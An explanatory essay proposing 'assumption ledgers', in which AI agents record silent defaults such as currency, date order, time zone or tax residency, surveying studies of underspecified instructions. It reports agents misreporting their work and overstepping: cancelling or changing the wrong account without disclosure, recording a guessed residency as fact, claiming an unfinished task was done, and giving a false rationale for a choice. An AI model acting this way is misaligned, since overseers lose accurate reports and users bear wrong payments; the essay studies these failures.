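# Assumption ledgers: AI agents that record the defaults they choose

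## What a silent default is, and why someone would want it written down

An assumption ledger is a list in which an AI agent records the choices it made where its instructions left something open. In an ordinary case, someone requests a payment without naming the currency, or a report without naming the time zone, and the agent has to choose one. If it doesn't tell anyone what it chose, the result can look sound but differ from what the person meant.

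An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, over many steps, to act on a person's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users often state the agent's goal in everyday language, and that developers give the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent works. The model picks a tool and fills in its parameters. The tool runs and returns output, which the model reads before calling another tool, asking the user a question or reporting that it has finished. Trouble starts when the user's request leaves out some of the parameters. A person might write only "pay this bill", but a payment tool needs an amount, a currency and a date, so the agent must put something in each field.

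The *overseer* is the person who reviews the agent's work and can correct or stop it. This is often whoever gave the instruction, though in a company it may be someone else. Overseers of agents see less than users of chatbots do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways such arrangements fail, notes that an agent that works without input at every step gives people fewer chances to intervene before its actions take effect. A chatbot's user can read a bad answer and ignore it, but an agent's overseer may read about a payment after the money has gone.

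### Underspecified instructions and defaults

People leave details out of instructions because this normally works. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) traces the habit to ordinary conversation, where speakers rely on shared knowledge of their surroundings and rarely spell everything out. An agent can often find the missing detail itself. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. The wording does not settle which items the user wants, but the agent can find out by checking the cart and the checklist, so ordering the whole cart would be a failure to check.

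An instruction is *underspecified* when it still permits more than one reading given all available context. She and colleagues use nearly the same definition, and they distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the words alone. Underspecification also depends on what the agent can find out, so the same request may be underspecified in one office and clear in another where every supplier is German.

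A *default* is the value an agent uses for something the instruction and the available data leave open. Defaults are not bad in themselves, and nobody could delegate anything without them. Some come from the model's training and others from the software it operates. In one test in *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent had to share notes with a person whom, judging by the instruction, the user knew only slightly. The sharing menu was preset to "Full Access", and the agent left it there.

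A *silent default* is a default that affects the result and that the agent does not disclose to the person relying on it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who depends on public transport, books accommodation based on an agent's travel plan, and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car. One sentence in the plan stating that assumption would have prevented the mistake. Song and colleagues profiled 18 models on everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Google's models and the Qwen models more often left them unstated.

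### An invoice for "1.500"

Suppose an office manager forwards an invoice to an agent with the words "please pay this on time". The invoice is for "1.500", names no currency, and is due by 5 pm on 03/04/2026. Nothing in the mailbox or the accounts clarifies any of these details.

The amount "1.500" means one and a half in the United States, where a point marks the decimals, and fifteen hundred in Germany, where it separates the thousands. Microsoft's *Locale-sensitive number grouping* shows the same number in both notations, 1,234,567.89 and 1.234.567,89. Whether someone would write one and a half with three decimals depends on the currency. The Bahraini dinar divides into a thousand smaller units, as Wikipedia's *ISO 4217* notes, so "1.500" is a normal way to write a dinar and a half. The missing currency therefore also affects how to read the amount, and a wrong guess about the amount is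 off by a factor of 1,000.

Most European readers would read the date as 3 April, and American readers would read it as 4 March, 30 days earlier. The invoice gives the year in full, so only the day and month are ambiguous. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)*, a short guide from the web's standards body, lists three readings of 02/04/03, because a two-digit year might also come first.

The hour is also ambiguous, because 5 pm in Berlin is normally 11 am in New York, which puts the two deadlines six hours apart. That holds on both candidate dates, but between them, from 8 to 29 March 2026, the gap is five hours because the US changes its clocks first. American clocks go forward on the second Sunday of March, according to NIST, the US standards institute, and European clocks go forward on the last Sunday, according to the Council of the EU's *Seasonal time changes*.

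Two possible amounts, two dates and two time zones give eight readings, not counting different currencies. Settling one question doesn't settle the others. A German supplier would probably mean 1,500, 3 April and Berlin time, while an American supplier would probably mean 1.5, 4 March and New York time. But a British supplier would probably mean 1.5 and 3 April, because the British write the decimal point as Americans do and put the day first as Germans do.

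Each of these readings is valid somewhere, so no step raises an error. Both amounts are proper numbers, both dates exist, and the payment form accepts either. If the invoice had been dated 25/04/2026, reading it month-first would have failed because there is no twenty-fifth month, and that error would have been a useful warning. Oracle (2014) warns in a language guide for its Solaris operating system that computers often misinterpret data files in local formats when the files are moved to a system set up for another country.

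So the agent picks 1,500 euros and 3 April, Berlin time, and reports that it has paid the invoice on time. Even if the report includes the amount and the date, they will look like facts copied from the page. If the supplier meant 4 March, it will presumably send a reminder, but if it meant 1.5 euros, the company has overpaid by 1,498.50 euros and may never find out.

The damage can spread beyond the payment, because an agent uses its earlier results in later steps. The same 1,500 may go into the monthly budget and then affect whether the company decides it can afford something else. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, complained of this pattern in programming work. According to The Decoder's summary in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, models make wrong assumptions, keep building on them without checking, and do not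 ask for clarification. This is one programmer's impression, not a measurement, and models have improved a good deal since.

### A mistake older than AI

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that cost $125 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to an error in units. During its nine-month flight the spacecraft fired small thrusters to take momentum out of its flywheels, and each firing nudged it off course. Software on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the trajectory. The file was supposed to use newton-seconds but used pound-force seconds instead. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing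 by that factor.

The navigators began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong. But they handled the discrepancies by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting problems. The last course correction aimed for a first closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Corrected calculations after the loss gave 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80 km. Edward Stone, director of the laboratory that navigated the spacecraft, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

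This case differs from the invoice because a written specification required a particular unit, newton-seconds. The people who produced the file breached the specification, and the trajectory modelers assumed that they had complied. Strictly speaking, then, the modelers did not choose a default. But like the agent, they assumed that a bare number was in one unit and carried on, with no line anywhere marking this as something to check.

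Such a line might have saved the orbiter. The spacecraft routinely sent Earth its own figures for the velocity changes, and the board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. A note reading "values taken as newton-seconds, not checked" could have prompted someone to make that comparison. But people who trust a specification may not think of the unit as an assumption, in which case they would not have written the note. An agent that keeps a ledger may likewise leave out defaults it doesn't recognize as assumptions.

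### How a wrong default differs from other errors

A wrong default is easily confused with other problems in an agent's work. The difference matters because the usual checks catch those problems but miss wrong defaults.

| Error | An example with an invoice | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The agent enters a bank account number that appears nowhere in its sources | Comparing the payment with the sources |
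| Arithmetic slip | The agent adds 1,000 and 500 and gets 1,400 | Doing the sum again |
| Disobeyed instruction | The overseer forbade payments above 1,000, and the agent pays 1,500 | Comparing the payment with the instruction |
| Wrong default | The agent pays 1,500 where the supplier meant 1.5 | A fact from outside, such as the supplier's answer to a question |

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the last row. It studies questions about Indian mutual funds, where one fund comes in a Direct and a Regular plan with the same portfolio but different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan of one fund returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. If someone asks for "the returns" of the fund, an assistant can give either figure and be correct. But if that person has a million rupees in the other plan, the answer is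 off by about 29,300 rupees.

Yadav and colleagues call this *frame collapse*. A question allows several readings, and the model picks one without finding out whether it is the right one and without telling the user. Anyone who checks the figure against the data will find it there and accept it. The AI judge they tried caught figures with the wrong label once it knew what each data field meant, but it still passed answers when the model had silently chosen another reading.

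Much the same happens in work with no single right figure. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the period or place from research questions, then gave both versions to agents that search the web and write long reports. The reports on the stripped questions met the original need less well. But for the agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly, so checking the citations would not have alerted a reader to the problem. Some agents asked for the missing detail and others stated an assumption, but most often they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of AI agents that do financial analysis, also separately counts "right number, wrong account" errors, where the value is correct but the agent has attached it to the wrong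 concept, period or entity.

These errors are harder to separate than a table makes them look. She and colleagues describe a clear case of disobedience, in which the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends him $30. In their clear case of an unjustified reading, the user asks the agent to "handle" a request and it pays some overdue tickets. The "Full Access" setting is somewhere between the two, because the instruction did hint at the recipient. If the mailbox had contained an older invoice from the same supplier marked "EUR 1.500,00", paying 1.5 would have been a failure to look, like the order for the whole cart.

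### The proposal

Under the proposal, the agent keeps working but lists the defaults it chose. For the invoice, the list would need only four lines. The agent read "1.500" as fifteen hundred, though it could mean one and a half. It assumed the currency was euros. It read the date as 3 April, though it could be 4 March, and it took 5 pm to be Berlin time. An office manager who knows the supplier can check these in a few seconds. A usable ledger would leave out defaults that don't meaningfully affect the result, and a full entry would also give the agent's reasons.

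Other remedies solve only part of the problem. Everyone could write dates in the year-first form that W3C recommends, such as 2026-04-03, but an office manager can't control how suppliers write theirs. The agent could stop and ask about every gap, but answering four questions per invoice might be as much work for the manager as paying the bills without the agent. The surrounding software also keeps an *action log*, an automatic record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. The log would show a payment of 1,500 euros on 3 April, but not which of those values the agent copied and which it chose.

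Whether a ledger is worth having depends on three things researchers can test. One is whether the list is complete and true. The agent writes the list, and may leave out a default it didn't recognise as one, or record a different value from the one it used. A list with three correct lines and a fourth missing could even do harm if the overseer assumes it is complete.

Another question is whether people use the ledger. It helps only if someone reads it, notices a wrong entry and acts on it. For a payment, they have to do this before the money is sent.

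The last issue is that a ledger takes time to read and reduces autonomy, and people hand work to agents largely so they don't have to attend to every step. An agent that handles forty invoices a week and records four lines for each will produce 160 lines a week, and if it usually guesses right, nearly all of them will need no correction.

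## How agents come to use the wrong unit, date, time zone or currency

Whether an agent notices that it has chosen a default depends partly on where the default came from. An agent that has to guess between euros and dollars may well notice, but one that copies a number from a badly labelled field probably won't, because it saw only one number to copy.

The most direct evidence comes from Yadav and colleagues' work on Indian mutual funds. Indian rules define fund products and taxes precisely, and fund prices are public, so the researchers could calculate the right answer for every reading of a question and check which reading a model had used. They ran three experiments, each changing one part of what the model saw.

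### A vague field name

The first experiment used 22 questions, each with one precise wording and two vague ones. A lookup tool supplied the data, and the prompt included an instruction to use any data received. In one condition the tool returned every figure the question might refer to, with clear labels. In another it returned a single figure whose name didn't make clear exactly what it measured. The main test used the models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B.

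For 14 of the questions, the single figure was not what the user had asked for. When the three models had only that figure, they gave 96 wrong answers out of 126, compared with 7 out of 126 when they had the labelled figures. They flagged a problem or asked about it in only 18 of the 126 single-figure answers. Including four more questions where the single figure was the right one, they asked the user a question in 1 of 162 answers.

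In one case the user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money people put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned a record with a "growth" field of 84955. This was the month's change in the funds' total value, which also goes up when share prices rise. GPT-4.1 replied that the net inflow was 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). The actual net inflow was 29,329 crore, so the answer was 2.9 times the correct figure.

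Another question was whether a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The category had returned 8.2%. The tool gave 7.6% for the index, a figure that left out dividends, and all nine answers were that the funds had beaten it. The Indian regulator requires this comparison to include dividends. With them, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds.

Better field names solve only part of this. The researchers repeated the test on three small models, keeping the single figure but giving its field an accurate name, such as "aum_change_cr" for a change in assets. Where the record was about a different company, fund or plan from the one in the question, answers with a false label fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. Where it measured something close to what the user wanted, as in the "growth" case, they fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. The models often seem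 to label the figure with the user's own word, so when someone asks for the net inflow and one number comes back, they call it the net inflow. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the overall improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The mistake is also partly reasonable. A manager who asks a clerk for the net inflow and gets back a single number would probably assume it answered the question. The scoring was also strict, because an answer that correctly named what the figure measured still counted as wrong if it didn't mention the alternative. But a person with financial training rechecked 50 answers without seeing the scores and largely agreed about which were wrong.

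Newer models don't necessarily do better. Yadav and colleagues gave the same 14 questions to five more models. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 99 of 126 answers wrong, slightly worse than the original three models, and three small open-weight models each got 106 to 113 wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 38 wrong, and in the other 88 it flagged the missing information or asked for it.

### The first option on display

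In the second experiment, eleven current models answered questions about ten real funds, using a table or a search tool that covered both the Direct and the Regular plan. When the question specified everything, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time, so they could read the data. When the question left the plan open, most models gave both figures. Of the 145 answers that showed both plans, 130 began with the one in the first column, and swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

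This is a mild failure, since the reader can see both figures and their labels. It matters if people act on the first number they read, which the researchers didn't test. More worryingly, Grok 4.7 called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed Regular first, and in none of those that listed it second. This small exploratory result suggests that a model can give a plausible reason for a choice that actually came from the column order. A ledger entry with that reason would mislead the person checking it.

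Of the 713 answers, 149 gave only one reading and didn't mention the other. Five of the eleven models produced 140 of these, and Opus 5.5 and Sol produced none. Opus 5.5 and Sol also did the scoring, and the 713 include only answers on which they agreed. However, a model from outside the test group rechecked 160 of the two models' own answers and also found none that left out the other reading without saying so.

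The order of results matters more when an agent acts on them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions for irreversible actions, such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name equally well. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

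| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, and no other exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and the tool's description says it returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
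| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often went ahead even when the count showed a second reservation. Most could report the count correctly when the researchers asked about it separately, so they had the information but didn't act on it. They could have found the second record with one more search, but most of the earlier agents looked at it in fewer than half of their runs. The newest models looked at it in every run and never went on to cancel.

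When nothing pointed to a second record, however, the newest models cancelled about as readily as the older ones. Zhao and colleagues show that no agent could do better. If everything an agent can read looks the same whether there is one record or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. It can ask every time or take the risk every time, unless it has a better search tool that lets it tell the cases apart.

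The researchers also tested this in an existing retail customer service benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

In one test, they made cancellation reversible for 13 earlier agents, so an agent could cancel first and mention the other reservation afterwards. Twelve of the agents cancelled when the search counted two records, but eleven of those twelve told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they cancelled.

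A user can also supply a wrong assumption. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to do something like deactivate an account and added that its owner had no projects, when the record showed one. The 27 earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user didn't mention projects, because stating the assumption gave them something to check. In the flight example, however, saying that there was only one reservation when the count was two made 18 earlier agents more likely to cancel, raising the rate from 65% to 78%.

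### A missing fact about the person

Sometimes a model supplies a default value even though nothing on the screen suggests one. Yadav and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with agents that could look up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices. In one case, an investor living outside India wanted to know how much money would arrive from selling a bond fund. India taxes such an investor's gain before the money reaches the bank, so this investor would receive 536,350 rupees. An agent that assumes the investor is an Indian resident answers 552,835 rupees, about $190 too much.

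When the researchers removed residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. In each of the 15 runs in which it read the profile, it also filled in a residency field with "resident", recording its assumption as if it were a fact about the investor.

In the second experiment, some investors wrote that they had "been investing" since 2021, which could mean one payment or a payment every month. All 81 answers that silently chose a reading assumed a single payment. For one fund over five years, the two readings give returns of 15.67% and 13.66% a year.

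Other agents did much better with the missing investor fact. When the fact was available in the profile, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up unprompted and answered correctly in all 20 runs, ten for each model. Gemini 3.5 Flash also looked it up in all 10 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 showed no problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in 2 of 10. The researchers had chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for this experiment because both failed in trial runs, so these two models' results show that the failure exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

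The 20 perfect runs covered only two cases and are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. They tested whether the agents would look for a fact that was available, not what Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash would do if the profile had no residency in it, which is where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every time. An agent that carefully looks up one kind of fact may also still accept a doubtful number from a tool. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made no errors in these runs, got 99 of 126 answers wrong when a field name was vague.

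Training data may explain why the models default to a resident investor and a single payment, but nobody in these studies trained a model on different data to see whether the defaults changed. Most people who hold Indian funds presumably live in India, and text about investing often uses examples with one payment. Yadav and colleagues say only that these defaults are consistent with what the models learned in training.

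### Outdated rules

The link to training is clearer when a rule has changed on a known date. In July 2024 India raised its tax on long-term gains from shares from 10% to 12.5%, and raised the exempt amount from 100,000 to 125,000 rupees. GPT-4.1's training data ends before then, and the model applied the old rule. It calculated the test investor's tax as 23,516 rupees instead of 26,145. GPT-4.1 was wrong in all five runs when the prompt gave the facts about the investor but not the new rule, and right in all five when the prompt included the current rule.

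Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) found something similar in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark in which agents work in copies of four office services. The file-storage service Box, one of the four, introduced a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models. Giving the agents the relevant documentation raised their scores by 19 points on tasks that used Hubs, but by only about 3 on other Box tasks. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to build a hub with an unrelated feature called Collections, got empty responses and reported that it had finished.

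An outdated tax law is a default in the sense that the user didn't say which law to apply, but using it is closer to making a false statement about the law, because only one law was in force. It is also harder for the agent to disclose, since a model that has never seen the new rule has no obvious reason to list the old one as an assumption. Recording the rule's date would help, because a reader could then see that it was old.

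### Dates and numbers in other languages

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow local conventions, using 1,600 office tasks in eight settings: American and British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Each task has a fictional user with a job and a location, and the files follow local practice. In a French task, the agent has to check a travel claim for 112 km at 0,38 euros per km and report the amount. The right answer is "42,56", and an agent that writes "42.56" fails even though its arithmetic is correct.

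The researchers inspected 400 failed runs by hand and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 6.8% of the English failures to the use of the wrong country's conventions, such as American date order or a decimal point in place of a comma. In the other languages the share was 21.4%, and in Chinese it was 26.9%.

These are shares of failed runs, not of all tasks. If an agent failed half of its tasks and a fifth of those failures were format mistakes, it would get the format wrong in one task in ten. Agents also failed more often outside English, so the number of format mistakes probably rose along with their share.

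Ranaldi and colleagues call this the main reason agents did worse in other languages. Their design doesn't fully support that claim, because they wrote different tasks for each setting and some sets may have been harder. They acknowledge this limitation. The models also varied widely, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to some very small ones.

The mileage table in the French task used a decimal comma ("0,38"), so the convention wasn't really open, and an agent that wrote "42.56" had ignored that evidence. This is a milder mistake than misreading the "1.500" on the invoice, because a French colleague would probably still understand the figure.

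*BABELARENA*, by Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), translates the same 699 tasks into 23 languages to avoid the problem of unequal tasks. An AI model then labelled the main cause of failure in 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Language-specific errors made up only 3% to 5% of failures, depending on the agent's model, and most of those errors involved tools, for example a search term in the wrong language.

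That looks much less serious than the figure from Ranaldi and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Kuang and colleagues left dates and other values that the software depends on in their original form so that the tasks would still work. An agent working in Thai therefore had fewer chances to get a Thai date wrong. Their list of possible errors includes the wrong date, number, currency or unit format, but they don't report how often this error occurred.

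Kuang and colleagues offer some evidence that models fall back on English. In 2,000 runs where an agent had strayed from the user's language, 91.2% of the recorded switches were to English. Often this was harmless, as when an agent announced in English that it would check the weather. But in one Telugu shopping task, Qwen 3.8 Max began with English search terms, which found nothing in a Telugu catalogue, and went on to make 158 product searches for a task that took five in English. The researchers suspect that the English announcements come from training data, but they left that for later work.

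### Values built into tools and machines

A tool can have its own default, like the sharing menu preset to "Full Access". In the experiment with the investor abroad, one tool calculated sale proceeds as if the investor were a resident, and it had no setting to change this. In all 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found out that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 of them it repeated the tool's figure anyway. When Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool that calculated tax under the old rule, it passed on the result in all five runs. In an exploratory test, a tool that reported returns only for a single payment caused errors in 35 of 72 answers to people who paid monthly.

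A default built into a tool is hard to record in a ledger. An agent could correctly write that the investor lives abroad and still report a figure that assumes the investor doesn't. To record the default accurately, the agent would have to know what the tool assumes, and the tool may not show that.

A wrong default may also come from the computer's own settings. The programming language Python, for example, normally uses the machine's time zone when it converts a date and time without a zone into a timestamp. Suppose an agent runs on a server set to UTC, the world's reference time, and schedules a payment for 5 pm on 3 April. If the supplier meant Berlin time, the payment would go out at 7 pm there, two hours late, although nobody chose UTC for the payment. None of the experiments in this section varied the machine's settings, so they don't show how often this happens to agents.

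### Wrong time zone or wrong calculation

An agent can get a time wrong through a wrong default or a calculation error. If a payment is due at 5 pm in Berlin, the agent might take the deadline to be 5 pm in New York, or it might correctly take it as Berlin time but convert it to 10 am in New York instead of the usual 11 am. A ledger could reveal the first mistake but not the second, because the entry "5 pm taken as Berlin time" would be true even though the payment would go out at the wrong time.

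*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) measures the second kind of mistake. Its title refers to cases where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong time, such as the night the clocks go forward, when one minute after 1:59 am is 3:00 am. Some models also rounded Nepal's offset, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC. The benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated questions and 500 others that are more realistic, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. Where a question depends on the current time, the prompt gives the date, time and time zone.

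On the realistic questions, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8%. The small open-weight models that produced usable answers scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. Part of that gap was due to formatting, since one of these models, Phi-4, rose from 28% to 45% when the prompt specified the answer format. The scores are a poor guide to what current agents would do, because all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026 and an agent that can run code could use a date library for these calculations.

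The benchmark also includes times that are ambiguous even when the zone is known. On the night the clocks go back in New York, 1:30 am happens twice. The questions include an instruction to use the first 1:30, use the second, give both, or decline to answer. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes the choice that a ledger would record. An experiment on defaults would omit both the instruction and the time zone, then record what the model assumed and whether it mentioned the assumption.

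### Currency and physical units

None of these studies tests currency or physical units separately. Every amount in the fund experiments was in rupees. Yadav and colleagues include unit and scale in their list of fourteen things a financial question can leave open, but they varied neither in their three experiments. Ranaldi and colleagues use local currencies in their tasks, but the mismatches they describe involve date order and decimal marks.

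The results on field names do suggest how such errors could arise. A field called "amount" with no currency, or "weight" with no unit, resembles the "growth" field. If the user asks for a price in dollars and the tool returns 1500, an agent could well answer "$1,500". This is an inference from a similar case and still needs testing. Units may be easier to get right, since a weight that is wrong by a factor of two can look odd in a way that a net inflow doesn't, but they may also be harder, because people who always work in one unit tend not to write it down.

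### How often users meet these errors

Nearly all of these results come from situations that researchers built to make a wrong default possible. Yadav and colleagues state that they didn't measure how often real users leave a detail unspecified. Zhao and colleagues added the second Sophia Silva to the database themselves.

*Agent-Diff* comes closer to a general error count, though its tasks are also artificial. Pysklo and colleagues had an AI model label about 4,000 runs using 31 types of error, including "assumption error", but merged these into six broad categories when reporting the results. The largest category, reasoning failures, appeared in 53.6% of runs. It combines sixteen types, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make wrong assumptions.

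Estimating how often agents silently choose a wrong default requires multiplying three numbers: the share of requests that leave something important open, the share of those in which the agent picks a value without saying so, and the share of those picks that are wrong. The experiments mostly measure the second. The first depends on how users write their requests, and the third depends on who the users are.

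The third number can make a big difference. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one request in ten leaves residency open, the agent always assumes the investor is resident in India, and one investor in twenty lives abroad. The agent would then silently guess in 10% of requests but be wrong in only 0.5% of all requests, even if the default showed up in 20 runs out of 20. All of those errors would fall on the investors abroad, who would get a wrong figure every time they left out where they live.

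## What an entry records and which defaults belong in the ledger

A ledger *entry*, the line for one default, needs to include more than the value the agent chose. Suppose an investor living abroad receives a payout figure calculated for residents of India. A line such as "taxed as a resident" could be enough for the investor to catch the mistake, but they would also need the figure for a non-resident to judge how much it matters.

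### Seven fields

A full entry has seven fields: the open question, the value the agent used, where that value came from, the plausible alternatives, how each would affect the result, whether anyone can still undo the step, and the later actions that depend on it.

A value can come from the user, the data, a tool's preset or a guess. A value the user stated outright isn't a default and doesn't need an entry. Many values, though, mix evidence with guesswork. For example, the digits in "1.500" come from the invoice, but the agent chose to read them as fifteen hundred. Where a value came from is hard to reconstruct later. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a set of practices for instructing coding agents, warns that finished code gives little sign of which assumptions were the developer's own. Recording the source would also have helped when Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the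 missing residency, because the model would have had to write "guess" next to "resident" or make a false entry.

Recording the alternatives matters because people may not know they exist. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the price for state residents, and the teacher checks it against the website and approves the purchase. At the door, the school owes a surcharge because some of the children aren't residents. An entry reading "resident tickets" might not have helped a teacher who didn't know that other visitors pay more. The researchers also showed 48 people an AI's data analysis and asked what they would try next, and the participants rarely thought of specific alternative choices themselves.

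The last two fields show how urgent a correction is and how much else has to be corrected with it. *ORCHID-SAGE* (Arróyave, 2026) describes a record-keeping standard for databases of alloy properties. Under this standard, when someone changes a decision, every step that depends on it, directly or indirectly, counts as out of date and has to run again. If the office manager corrects the invoice payment but not the monthly budget, the budget still contains the wrong amount.

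### The ledger for the invoice

Suppose the agent handles the invoice on 20 February 2026 and schedules the payment for noon Berlin time on 3 April. The payment form was preset to euros and the office calendar to Berlin time. Suppose also that a euro costs 1.15 dollars.

| Field | Amount | Currency | Date | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What number is "1.500"? | Which currency? | Which day is 03/04? | 5 pm where? |
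| Value used | 1,500 | Euros | 3 April | Berlin |
| Where it came from | Digits from the invoice, reading guessed | Tool preset | Guess | Tool preset |
| Alternatives | 1.5 | Dollars, among others | 4 March | New York |
| Effect if the alternative is right | Overpaid by 1,498.50 euros | Overpaid by about 196 euros, if dollars | Paid 30 days late | None |
| Can it be undone? | Until the payment goes out, then only by a refund | Same as the amount | Until the March deadline passes | Until the payment goes out |
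| What depends on it | Payment, monthly budget | Payment, monthly budget | Payment date, cash forecast | Payment time |

The manager has until 3 April to correct the amount but only until 4 March to correct the date. If the agent sends the ledger with the payment confirmation, it arrives too late for the manager to correct either.

The entry for the hour doesn't belong in the ledger. At 5 pm in New York it is 11 pm in Berlin, so a payment at noon in Berlin is on time under either reading. That leaves the manager three lines to check.

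### The materiality test

A default is *material* if replacing it with another plausible value would change the result by more than a stated tolerance. Agents make too many choices to list them all. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 223 analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour, 204 of them by AI agents, and extracted about 18 decisions from each.

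To apply the test, the agent lists everything the request leaves open. For each item, it replaces the value it used with each plausible alternative and recomputes the result. It records the default in the ledger if any alternative changes the result by more than the tolerance. For financial questions, Yadav and colleagues provide a checklist of fourteen dimensions.

| Group | What a question can leave open |
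|---|---|
| What the question refers to | The company, fund or index; the plan and payout option; the unit and scale |
| How to measure it | The type of figure; the period and end date; one payment or monthly payments; before or after charges and tax |
| What to judge it against | The comparison; the investor's objective; the measure of risk |
| Context | The country; the investor's tax status; the state of the market; the age of the data and rules |

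The list comes from regulations and practice, not from real users' questions. A fixed list can prompt an agent to consider something it would have overlooked, but the list will also have gaps. Balaji and colleagues report that when an earlier study sorted AI analysts' choices into 21 fixed categories, about a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them.

For software, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes searching for cases in which plausible readings of the requirements lead to different behaviour. If a shop specifies free delivery "from 50 euros" on one page and "over 50 euros" on another, an order for exactly 50 euros reveals the ambiguity because it qualifies under only the first wording. An order for 80 euros doesn't reveal it, since it qualifies under both.

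The next step is to substitute values. Yadav and colleagues give five correct answers to the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?"

| Reading | Return per year |
|---|---|
| Regular plan, gains kept in the fund, three years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, gains kept in the fund, three years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, gains paid out, three years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, monthly payments, five years | 13.66% |
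| Direct plan, one payment, five years | 15.67% |

Only valid readings count as plausible alternatives. It would be a mistake to use the unit price of the version that pays out its gains as the price of the version that keeps them. The resulting return of 3.62% therefore doesn't belong in the list of alternatives.

Whether a default passes the test depends heavily on the tolerance. For returns, Yadav and colleagues allowed a difference of 5% of the correct figure or half a percentage point, whichever was larger. For the Direct plan's 14.72% return, the tolerance is 0.74 percentage points. The Regular plan's return is 0.75 points lower, which exceeds the tolerance by a hundredth of a point, so the choice of plan is material.

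The choice of quantity matters as much. The gap of 29,300 rupees between the two plans, on a million invested, is only about 2% of the final balance, so a 5% tolerance on the balance would remove the choice of plan from the ledger, while a 5% tolerance on the yearly return keeps it. The yearly return is even more misleading for the payout version. It is 15.12%, compared with 13.97% for the version that keeps its gains, but the payout investor ends up with less money, 144.1 rupees for every 100 invested compared with 147.9. An entry that gives the effect in rupees would be more useful to someone choosing between them.

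Different quantities also need different tolerances. Yadav and colleagues allowed an error of 8% on a tax bill, so an answer that forgot a 4% levy on the tax would pass, but one that used the outdated rule would fail because it made the bill 10% too low. For money arriving in a bank account, they allowed only 0.5%.

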